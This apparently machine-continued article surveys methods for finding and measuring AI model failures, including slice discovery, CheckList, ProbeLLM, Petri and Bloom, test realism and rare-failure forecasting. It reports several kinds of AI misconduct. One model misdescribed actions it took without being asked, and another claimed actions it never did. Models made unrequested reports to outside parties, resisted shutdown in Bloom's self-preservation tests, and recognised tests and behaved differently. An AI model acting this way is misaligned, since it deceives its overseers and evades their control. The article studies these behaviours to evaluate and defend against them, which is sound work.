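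A shared pattern of failures may also have a cause other than a missing skill. Saban classes 836 of the 1,253 tasks as universal failures. Their answer keys and graders are the first things to check for errors, as with the images that every classifier got wrong.

### Hidden groups in chest X-rays

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested whether slice discovery finds larger gaps in accuracy than grouping cases by the attributes hospitals already record. They used 80% of a set of 223,228 chest X-rays to train a model to detect an enlarged heart, then compared its accuracy across 17 recorded categories, such as age, sex, race and type of image, and across 15 groups found by a simplified version of Domino.

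Accuracy varied more across the discovered groups (0.61 to 0.92) than across the recorded categories (0.80 to 0.94). This holds even though the paper is inconsistent about both upper figures. For the discovered groups, the abstract gives 0.90, but the main text and the results for each group give 0.92. For the recorded categories, the text gives 0.94, but the detailed results show 0.95 for patients with a collapsed lung.

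Bissoto and colleagues formed the groups on 22,263 validation images and measured accuracy on 22,281 separate test images, which rules out the possibility that the algorithm had just collected chance failures. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 11 of the 15 groups still differed significantly from the rest in accuracy.

More seriously, the algorithm used the model's predictions to form the groups and to assign the test images to them, which can create gaps by itself. The model detected 47% of enlarged hearts and cleared 94% of the other X-rays, for an overall accuracy of 87%. These figures imply that about 149 of every 1,000 X-rays showed an enlarged heart, and that the model flagged about 70 of those and 51 of the other 851.

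accuracy among flagged X-rays = 70 / (70 + 51) ≈ 0.58

accuracy among the rest = 800 / (800 + 79) ≈ 0.91

Sorting the X-rays by the model's answer, without looking at the images, would therefore produce almost the same range as the 15 groups did. The worst group, A5, looks much like the result of such a sort. The model called nearly every X-ray in it positive, so it detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly called only 2% of the other X-rays negative. Since 61% of the group had an enlarged heart, the model's accuracy on it was 0.61.

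Bissoto and colleagues argue that differences in how common the condition is cannot explain everything, because sensitivity (the share of enlarged hearts detected) also varied, from 0.10 to 0.98. But grouping by prediction also affects sensitivity, since a group selected for positive predictions will have high sensitivity and one selected for negative predictions will have low sensitivity. Recorded attributes such as age do not depend on the model's output, so the comparison favours the discovered groups. Repeating the comparison with groups based on image content alone would show how much of the difference remains.

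Some groups are still worth investigating. The second-worst group, A10, had an accuracy of 0.76 and contained many patients with pacemakers. A similar group appeared when the researchers switched to an embedding model trained on biomedical images. They retrained the classifier to do better on A10, and its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on patients with and without the condition) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on 200 test images with pacemaker annotations. That gain is about one standard error, so it could be due to chance.

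### When the whole group does better than the cluster

Suppose a model misses 10% of all stop signs and also 10% of stop signs in snow. In a test set with 200 snowy photos, it misses 20. An algorithm that looks for similar images with many errors might group 18 of those misses with only 6 of the 180 successes. The model's accuracy on this cluster is 25%, and everyone who looks at the cluster sees snow, even though the model misses no more signs in snow than elsewhere.

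Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often this kind of mistake happens. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 photos from an object recognition model's test set and described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then searched the test set for up to 40 photos matching each description, including photos the algorithm had not put in the group. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 points below its accuracy for that type of object.

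| What the students saw | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random failures | 35% |
| Groups from PlaneSpot, another slice discovery method | 49% |
| Groups from Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's lead over random failures was statistically significant. These percentages leave out 44 of the 180 descriptions, for which the researchers found fewer than 15 matching photos. The matching photos could include some of the failures that prompted the description, which may have made the percentages a little too high.

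Descriptions were no more reliable when the photos in a group had a clear theme. When at least 15 of the 20 photos fitted the description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all groups from the two algorithms. The three students who looked at each group all gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

The chest X-ray study seems to contain examples of the same problem. Sensitivity was only 0.17 in one group, which the researchers describe as older patients, but it was 0.45 for all patients over 60, close to the overall 0.47. Sensitivity was 0.10 in a group associated with men and a high body mass index, but it was 0.48 for all men and 0.47 for all patients with an index above 40. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients with these characteristics for manual assessment. Their figures for the complete categories do not support that, although they do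 not report results for men with a high index separately. Even for pacemakers, the original model's balanced accuracy was 70%, the same as for the whole test set.

### Testing the hypothesis on all matching cases

An evaluator can test a suspected weakness by describing it in words, collecting every case that fits the description, including those the model got right, and measuring accuracy on all of them. Finding the matching cases used to take the most work. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that uses language models to find them in text data.

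The SemSlicer paper gives the example of a toxic-comment classifier that seems to flag harmless comments about Muslims. A search for "muslim" or "islam" would miss comments that refer to Muslims in other words. SemSlicer turns the hypothesis into a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the text related to Muslims?" A strong language model can answer the question for eight sample texts, and a smaller, cheaper model then uses those answers as examples to label the whole dataset. The evaluator can edit the question at any point. For 6,000 comments, this cost between $0.26 and $9.56 per slice (a group of cases that share a trait), compared with an estimated $432 for crowd workers.

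The researchers tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose members were already known. Its average F1 was 72% without human help and 76% when a person edited the questions. Even the automatic version identified all seven slices on which the models did significantly worse, with one false alarm. Such imperfect slices can work because cases that do not belong usually just dilute the gap:

measured accuracy = q × accuracy on the slice + (1 − q) × accuracy on wrongly included cases

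SemSlicer's selection of comments that mention women had an F1 of only 43%. The model's accuracy was 93.5% overall, 87.3% on the true slice and 89.4% on SemSlicer's version, so the gap shrank but remained visible. Selection errors can also cause a false alarm when the wrongly included or omitted cases are not typical. On a set of hate speech tests, accuracy on the true slice about gay people was 70.6%, slightly above average, but accuracy on SemSlicer's version was 63.8%. Evaluators should therefore read a sample of the selected and the rejected cases before trusting the result.

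Reading the cases can also improve the hypothesis. One researcher who tried SemSlicer asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained words like "she". The researcher wanted texts about power imbalances between men and women, and found them with a new question.

The final test of a suspected weak group should use fresh data, because the worst of many groups looks bad partly by chance. If a model is right on 80% of cases and someone divides 1,500 of them at random into 15 groups of 100, the worst group will typically score about 73%. On new cases, that group would score about 80%. Evaluators can set aside part of the test data before they start searching, or collect new cases that match the group's description. Before they see the new results, they should write down the description and how large a gap they would count as a weakness.

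All these methods depend on what is in the data. *GH-ESD* (2025), which presents a slice discovery method for tasks such as object detection, points out that statistics may not reveal a failure mode with few examples in the evaluation set. If a test set contains only three stop signs in snow, no algorithm can form a meaningful cluster from them, so someone has to suspect that snow causes failures and find or create more examples.

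## Generating new inputs to search for failures

Training and test sets often come from the same source, so they tend to lack the same cases, and a model can score well without being tested on them. To test the missing cases, evaluators have to create new inputs. They also need a way to tell whether the model's output is wrong, since the new inputs have no labels.

### Tests written from rules

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) presented CheckList, a method that borrows from software testing. The tester lists the abilities a task requires, such as understanding negation or recognising names, and writes up to three types of test for each. The examples below come from tests of a commercial Google model that rates whether a text is positive or negative.

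- **Minimum functionality tests** are simple cases with an obvious answer. The template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces sentences such as "I didn't love the food", which are all negative. The model got 76.4% of them wrong.
- **Invariance tests** make a change that should not alter the answer, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline. Changing the place name altered the model's answer for 20.8% of tweets.
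- **Directional tests** make a change that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its rating more positive. After additions of this kind, the rating rose noticeably for 34.6% of tweets.

Invariance and directional tests need no labels, because they compare two outputs of the same model. They work on any collection of real inputs.

These tests revealed serious weaknesses in models with high test scores. One model was 91.3% accurate at deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, but it wrongly treated every test pair like "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" and "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" as duplicates. In a user study, people who used CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

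A model's failure rate on template sentences can differ from its error rate in real use, where few sentences may look like the template. Tests can also mislead when they expect an answer the model wasn't trained to give. Ribeiro and colleagues tested two research models that had been trained only on positive and negative labels, and counted an output as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. The models failed more than 80% of tests with neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian." Those failures therefore reflect the choice of cut-off as much as the models' grasp of language.

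### How ProbeLLM searches

CheckList covers only the abilities that a tester thinks of. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of what to test by treating testing as a search through a tree. Each node is a question that the model under test has already answered, and its children are new questions derived from it.

1. **Start from known failures.** The program asks questions from an existing benchmark until it has collected a set number of failures. These become the first nodes of two trees, one for broad search and one for local search.
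2. **Choose a tree and a node.** The program uses the selection rule explained below for both choices.
3. **Write a new question.** For a broad search, the program clusters the questions asked so far and picks a typical one from each cluster. A language model, the generator, then writes a question on a different topic from all of them. For a local search, the generator keeps the topic of the chosen question and changes details, such as a name.
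4. **Establish the answer.** The generator can search the web or run Python code to find and check the correct answer. The model under test then answers the question, and a judge model compares the two answers.
5. **Update the counts.** Every node on the path to the new question gets one more visit, plus one more failure if the model was wrong.
6. **Group the failures.** When the budget runs out, the program clusters the failures into failure modes.

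The selection rule has to balance returning to places with many failures against trying places that the search has hardly visited. It gives each child node a score and picks the highest:

score = p + β√( ln N(parent) / N(child) )

p is the model's error rate on questions derived from the child, N is the number of visits to a node, and β sets how strongly the rule favours nodes with few visits. Suppose β is 0.5 and the parent has 20 visits. Child A has produced 6 failures in 10 visits, and child B has produced 1 failure in 2 visits.

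A: 0.6 + 0.5 × √(ln 20 / 10) ≈ 0.87

B: 0.5 + 0.5 × √(ln 20 / 2) ≈ 1.11

The program chooses B. Its failure rate is lower, but two visits are too few to rule B out. If the next three questions derived from B produce no failures, its score drops to 0.60 and the program goes back to A.

To group the failures, the program first has a language model describe what went wrong in each one. It then embeds the question and description together, so that failures with similar topics and similar mistakes end up close to each other. A clustering algorithm finds the dense groups and sets isolated failures aside as noise. To name a group, a language model reads some typical failures and some from the group's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the evaluated model answered correctly. These pairs make an overly broad name less likely, but evaluators still need to measure accuracy on all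 cases that fit the group's description, as explained in the previous section.

### What ProbeLLM found

Huang and colleagues ran 100 searches from each of five benchmarks on 12 models. The models got 31% to 90% of the new questions wrong, depending on the model and benchmark. These rates are far above what users would see, because the search concentrates on weak spots.

The comparison with existing benchmarks is more informative. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the benchmarks and ProbeLLM each supplied about 240 failures that fitted into a cluster. The benchmark failures formed 4 clusters and ProbeLLM's formed 19. For the other three models, the benchmark failures formed 2 to 6 clusters and ProbeLLM's formed 10 to 18. When the researchers clustered an equal mix of failures from the two sources, few clusters contained both.

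Huang and colleagues also compared ProbeLLM with two other automated methods, using each to test Llama 3.1 8B. AutoDetect looks for weaknesses in general, while PAIR rewrites prompts to get around a model's safety training. They included PAIR only as a reference point because it has a different purpose.

| Method | Wrong answers, by benchmark | Failures outside any cluster |
|---|---|---|
| ProbeLLM | 71% to 90% | 37% |
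| AutoDetect | 38% to 67% | 61% |
| PAIR | 35% to 46% | 77% |

Some of the failures come from mistakes in the new questions, and as with image benchmarks, these mistakes matter more as models improve. Human reviewers judged the reference answer correct for 93.6% of the questions they checked. If a model were marked wrong on all of the other 6.4%, those questions would make up 8% of the failures of Llama 3.1 8B, which got 80% of its questions wrong on average, and 22% of the failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which got 29% wrong.

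GPT-5.2's failures formed only 5 clusters, compared with 16 for GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023. Huang and colleagues conclude that newer models have eliminated whole categories of error and that the remaining ones lie in narrow specialties, such as a topic in spectroscopy. But the number of failure modes depends heavily on which model writes the questions. GPT-5.2 had 10 clusters when Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 70B wrote them. Llama 3.3 70B also produced the highest failure rate for GPT-5.2, 46%, but it is weaker than GPT-5.2, so some of its reference answers may have been wrong.

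### Training a model to ask difficult questions

ProbeLLM's generator reacts to earlier results, but it does not learn from them. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, instead trained a model to ask questions that another model gets wrong. Their targets were vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The questioner sees a photo and writes questions, the target answers them, and a larger model, the verifier, decides whether each question is valid and each answer correct. Only the questioner learns, by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with a high reward more likely. The reward for a question is

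reward = a(d₁ + d₂) × V(1 − C) − b(1 − V)

V is 1 if the question is valid, and C is 1 if the target answered correctly; otherwise each is 0. The questioner gains points only for valid questions that the target gets wrong, and it loses b points for an invalid question. The constant a sets the size of the gain. The two d terms reward variety. The term d₁ is higher when the question is less similar to earlier questions about the same photo that the target got wrong, and d₂ shrinks each time the questioner reuses the same opening words.

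Without the variety terms, the target got 66.7% of valid questions wrong, but the questioner kept using a few templates, such as questions that start with "How many". Adding the terms lowered the failure rate to 47.6% but made the questions much more varied. A search can therefore have a high failure rate because it keeps finding the same weakness.

The researchers tested the method on 1,000 photos with a small target model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The 47.6% failure rate compares with 39.9% for the best method without reinforcement learning and 32.2% for the untrained questioner. Training the questioner on existing benchmark questions first raised the rate to 50.7%. Without this step, the questions covered 126 distinct skills, such as detecting damage or comparing parts, against 109 for the best alternative, the untrained questioner. These figures count the skills tested, not separate failures. The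 version trained on benchmark questions first also covered only 109, so its higher failure rate did not come with broader coverage.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the final results, which guards against a questioner that has learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes. But people agreed with Gemini on only 80% of the sampled verdicts about validity and 75% of those about correctness. Errors that affect all methods equally would not create a lead of 8 points, but the trained questioner writes more complicated questions, which may be harder to judge. One question was which traffic light is immediately left of a train and south-west of the stop sign above it. Few users would ask this, so a failure on it may not matter much in practice.

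Larger targets failed less often. The failure rate fell to 29.4% for Qwen3-VL-8B, but rose to 39.0% with a larger questioner. Some weaknesses hardly depended on the target's size. On questions about recognising signs, the failure rate was 57.5% for the smallest target and 49.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B, while on questions about fine differences it fell from 58.2% to 12.2%. All the targets were small, so these rates are a poor guide to how leading models would perform.

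### Petri: searching through whole conversations

Some failures appear only in long conversations and can't be checked against an answer key. For example, an assistant might flatter a user or use its access to a company's files in ways nobody intended. Petri, a free tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, uses two other models, an auditor and a judge, to look for such behaviour.

Researchers give Petri a list of seed instructions, which describe in ordinary language what to investigate. For each one, the auditor makes a plan and writes the target model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company would normally provide. It then plays the user, invents tools for the target and makes up the results when the target uses them. If a conversation is unproductive, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. The judge model then scores each transcript for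 traits such as deception and flattery. Researchers receive the scores, summaries and transcripts, with the most worrying transcripts flagged for reading.

Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions. In some conversations, a model working as an agent in a fictional company found evidence of wrongdoing and tried to report it without being asked. Anthropic then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models reported less often when the system prompt gave them less freedom to act, and when the company's leaders were not involved. Some models even reported harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, which suggests that familiar story patterns influenced them more than the degree of harm did. This kind of experiment is more useful than an average score because it shows when the behaviour occurs.

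Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181, and measures to make the conversations more realistic. In tests with this version, xAI's Grok 4 showed a pattern of taking actions nobody had requested and then misdescribing them when asked. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on how many of the seed instructions could prompt a given behaviour, which is largely arbitrary.

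*Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that version 3.0 of Petri followed in May 2026. The new version separates the auditor and the target into components that users can change independently, and connects Petri to Bloom, a tool that measures one chosen behaviour in depth. Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral. The UK's AI Security Institute has used Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

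An add-on called Dish runs the target inside the software it works with in real use, such as the coding tool Claude Code. Meridian Labs, which developed Dish with the institute, says the target then receives its real system prompt and tool descriptions, so the auditor has less to invent.

### Models that recognise a test

Realism matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in use. Better behaviour makes the results too favourable, while worse behaviour may occur if the model treats the test as a simulation without real consequences. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often the model acted covertly.

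The simplest measure of whether a model recognises tests is how often it mentions, without prompting, that it may be in one. This gives a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Asking the model afterwards gives something closer to an upper bound. The two measures can move in opposite directions, so counting only unprompted mentions can be misleading. When the AI Security Institute tested two versions of Claude, the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6, but the rate at which the models identified tests when asked rose from 12.5% to 45.5%.

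*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured recognition more systematically by showing 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use. The models' AUROC for telling the two apart ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best.

These figures depend on how researchers collect the data. In one experiment, all the models rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as the most natural, and the identity of the assistant explained 11% of the variation in their ratings. A set with many Claude conversations can therefore make tests look easier to recognise than a set with many from other models. The figures also depend on the wording of the question, and a wording that works well for one model can work badly for another. Li and colleagues choose the wording separately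 for each model and partly correct for the assistant's identity, but they cannot correct for a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer.

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can look there for signs that it distinguishes tests from real use, without asking it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier using the internal activity of each of six models could tell test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested.

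### How well realism measures work

In Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried to make target models less likely to recognize that they are being tested. It rewrote the seed instructions with more concrete detail and added a filter that makes the auditor revise implausible messages before the target sees them. Together, these changes lowered the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested unprompted by a median of 47.3% across models. However, the results for Opus 4.6 show that fewer mentions do not necessarily mean less recognition.

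*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses a metric called the realism win rate. A judge model sees one transcript from a test and one from real use, and has to pick the real one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakenly picks the test transcript. If the two kinds of transcript were indistinguishable, the rate would be 50%.

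Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and program code. In scenarios that tempt a model to cheat on a programming task, this raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic tests. This result is mildly reassuring about the older tests, but it concerns one model and one behaviour, and the judge still spotted about two thirds of the more realistic tests.

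Realistic surroundings help less when the scenario itself is suspicious. In a test where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near 0% even with the real materials. A more detailed scenario raised it to 15.0%, and combining that scenario with the materials raised it to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests. A dramatic test may therefore get a low win rate simply because the real conversations in the comparison are mundane.

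*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested Dish and a method called critique refinement. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts four possible actions before each step of the conversation. A copy of the target criticises each draft, the auditor revises it twice, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. The table gives the realism win rates, with a separate baseline for Dish because its figures come from a smaller set of coding scenarios.

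| Target model | Petri alone | With critique refinement | Petri alone, coding | With Dish, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Even the best of these rates is far below 50%. Dish's gains were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Dish did not reduce unprompted mentions of being tested, but critique refinement did, most clearly for the Claude models. Critique refinement's win rates may be somewhat too high, since the target model both guided the revisions and judged the result. The method also lets the target model influence its own test, which a deceptive model could abuse, although Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this.

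More realistic conversations can drift from what the researchers wanted to test. On a scale from 0 to 1, adherence to the seed instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5, and fell by less for the other models. Anthropic had seen a related problem with Petri 2.0, where some models took fewer unrequested actions in the more realistic tests, apparently because they overlooked opportunities that were now surrounded by routine material. A better score after such changes is therefore weak evidence of better behaviour.

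Realism also changes which failures appear. Sonnet 4.6 often refused blunt harmful requests but complied when similar harm was part of routine work, sometimes after identifying the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 reported actions it had not carried out, more often in the longer, more realistic tasks. GPT-5.5 scored better in the realistic scenarios, mainly because it no longer took drastic steps such as emailing a regulator.

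Critique refinement takes a lot of computing. Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount for ordinary Petri conversations with up to 235 auditor turns instead of 30, which let the auditor try several approaches. The worst behaviour they found this way was more serious than with critique refinement, but the conversations that produced it were much less realistic. Longer searches are better for finding as many problems as possible, as long as the target rarely adapts its behaviour to tests. If it might, realistic conversations give more trustworthy evidence of how it would behave in use.

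## Measuring how often a known failure occurs

Searches such as ProbeLLM and Petri target a model's weak spots, so the failure rates they find are usually higher than the rate in actual use. Developers need the rate in actual use to judge how much a failure matters. If a model answers a million queries a day, even a failure that occurs once in a million queries will happen about once a day. To estimate this rate, evaluators must either know how common each kind of tested case is in actual use or draw a new random sample of real inputs.

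### Weighting the test results

Suppose a search suggests that a chatbot often gives unsafe advice about medicines for children, and that such questions make up 1% of its use. The evaluators test 200 of them and find 60 failures, then test 200 other questions and find 2. The raw failure rate is 15.5%, but weighting each kind of question by its share of use, as with the oversampled rare cases earlier, gives about 1.3%.

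raw share = (60 + 2) / 400 = 15.5%

rate in use = 0.01 × 60/200 + 0.99 × 2/200 = 0.30% + 0.99% ≈ 1.3%

The raw share is 12 times too high because questions about children's medicines make up half the tests but only 1% of use. They also account for 60 of the 62 failures in the tests, but after weighting by use, more than three quarters of failures would come from other questions.

Nearly all the uncertainty also comes from those other questions. With 2 failures in 200 tests, the 95% confidence interval for their failure rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, which puts the overall rate between 0.4% and 3.8%. Testing more ordinary questions would narrow this range much more than testing more of the questions the search singled out.

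Evaluators can divide their tests between the types of case in any proportion, and the weighted rate will still be right on average, as long as they test at least one case of every type and choose at random within each type. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) includes a proof of this.

The same idea works when every input has its own chance of selection:

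estimated rate = (1/n) × Σᵢ zᵢ · p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

n is the number of tests, and zᵢ is 1 if the model fails test i and 0 if not. p(x) is the probability of input x in use, and q(x) is the probability that the evaluators' method selects it. In the example, each question about children's medicines has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each other question has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The sum is 60 × 0.02 + 2 × 1.98 = 5.16, which divided by 400 gives 1.3% again.

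*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) sets out the conditions for this formula. Every input that can occur in use must have some chance of selection, because no weight can make up for inputs the tests can never include, such as questions in Welsh. The weights must also not vary too much. If a kind of case makes up half of use but only 0.1% of the tests, a sample of 1,000 will contain about one such case, and that single result can move the estimate by 50 percentage points. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n makes the estimate more stable, as *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains.

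The formula works only if p and q are known. ProbeLLM and Petri generate each new input in response to earlier results, so nobody can calculate how likely that input was to come up in the search or in real use. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) lists the need for an explicit, reproducible distribution of inputs as one of the two main difficulties in estimating rare failures. After such a search, evaluators therefore need a fresh random sample to measure the failure rate.

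### What a test without failures shows

The usual standard error formula fails when a model passes every test in a random sample. Evaluators can use the rule of three instead. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This follows from taking logarithms, since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. After 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound is 1%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and a system that answers a million queries a day could still fail 100 times daily.

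The bound covers only failures that the grader recognises. If the grader catches 60% of all failures, the bound on the true rate rises to 3/(0.6n), or 5/n.

It also assumes that the tests are independent, which near-duplicates are not. Suppose a program creates 300 tests by wording each of 60 questions in five ways. If the model always handles all five versions alike, the 300 tests contain no more information than 60 would, and the bound is 5% instead of 1%. In general,

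effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of versions of each question and ρ is the correlation between the results for versions of the same question. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 tests count as about 100, for a bound of 3%.

The correlation depends on the question. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) repeated test scenarios five times and also tried slightly altered versions of them. Results were consistent for scenarios that usually provoked the behaviour and for those that usually didn't, and varied only for those in between. But *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless-looking changes of wording could shift the chance of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, for one request from 1 in 5,000 to 45%. Rewording is therefore a good way to find failures,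 but a cautious evaluator who finds none will count each original question only once.

### Failures too rare to sample directly

A language model can fail on a question it has already answered safely many times, because it chooses its words partly at random. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

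Sampling 10,000 responses per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance weighting. They altered the model's internal activity so that it complied more often, sampled responses from the altered version, and weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses. The method requires access to the model's weights. Direct sampling could confirm estimates only down to about 1 in 10,000, so the lowest estimates, which reach 5 in a trillion, were not checked this way.

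Weighting can also fail when the inputs that cause a failure are rare. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that searches for the rarest failures often find no such input, which leads to a wrong estimate of zero. Their alternative works in stages, each of which keeps the cases closest to failure and generates more like them. If one case in ten gets through each of six stages, the failure rate is one in a million. They have tested this only on very small models, with one to four layers.

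### Forecasting from a smaller sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues try to predict failures that have not yet occurred in testing. Some queries come closer to causing a failure than others, and their method uses this difference.

1. For each test query, estimate p, the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
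3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high on the other.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/N, where N is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst query.

For example, suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and a straight line means it shrinks by another quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 queries is therefore 10⁻²·²⁵, or 0.6%, and for the worst of 100,000 it is 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or 2%.

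The method assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the model receives in use, and that the line stays straight beyond the observed scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect a straight line but doesn't guarantee one.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 queries asking for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most tests, the "behaviour" was producing one particular harmful sentence, because calculating that sentence's probability takes little compute. Forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The figure was 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000. About a third of the worst-query forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

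The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, which is much larger than you would expect from these percentages. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But many of the probabilities were tiny, so the average error was below 2 percentage points. In a smaller experiment with full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases. None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, while popular chatbots receive billions of queries a day.

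Later tests of the method have had mixed results. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real user prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset, and forecast the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, the true value was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast.

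This was a harsh test because it used only 44 prompts to fit the line, while the original experiments used 100 to 1,000. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 prompts and a similar measure on one small model, the forecasts were slightly too high on average. Forecasts for some other measures, such as response length, were also too high, apparently because a straight line can rise past the natural maximum of these measures.

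More data can show that the line bends, but a missing kind of prompt is harder to deal with. If one prompt in 10,000 is of an especially dangerous kind, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none, and the highest scores in that sample may give no sign of the danger.

Angell and colleagues report accurate forecasts for unseen queries using their own estimates of p. They had 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and split the rewordings at random, so almost every request had versions on both sides of the split. Their result therefore supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests, but not for new kinds of request.

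### How Bloom measures one behaviour

Anthropic released Bloom, the companion tool to Petri, in December 2025. Researchers describe one behaviour, which they may have found with Petri, and can add example conversations. Bloom then works in four stages.

1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and examples and writes a detailed account of what to measure and why.
2. **Ideation.** It invents scenarios that might provoke the behaviour, each with a situation, a user and a system prompt.
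3. **Rollout.** A model runs each scenario as a conversation with the target, playing the user and making up the results of any tools.
4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behaviour.

The reported rate is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. On self-preservation, which means resisting shutdown or replacement, Anthropic reports rates of 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 85% for Opus 4.1. Bloom designs its scenarios to provoke the behaviour, so these rates don't measure how often it occurs in use. Nobody knows how often similar situations arise in practice, so the figures can't be reweighted to correct for this.

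To test whether Bloom can tell models apart, Gupta and colleagues used system prompts to give Claude models ten odd traits, such as flattering users or defending inanimate objects. They ran 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with its ordinary version. Bloom clearly separated the two for nine of the ten traits. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the altered one. Most differences were large. For instance, the rate of defending objects rose from almost 0% to about 70%. With 50 conversations, a rate of 10% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a single run could easily miss a small difference.

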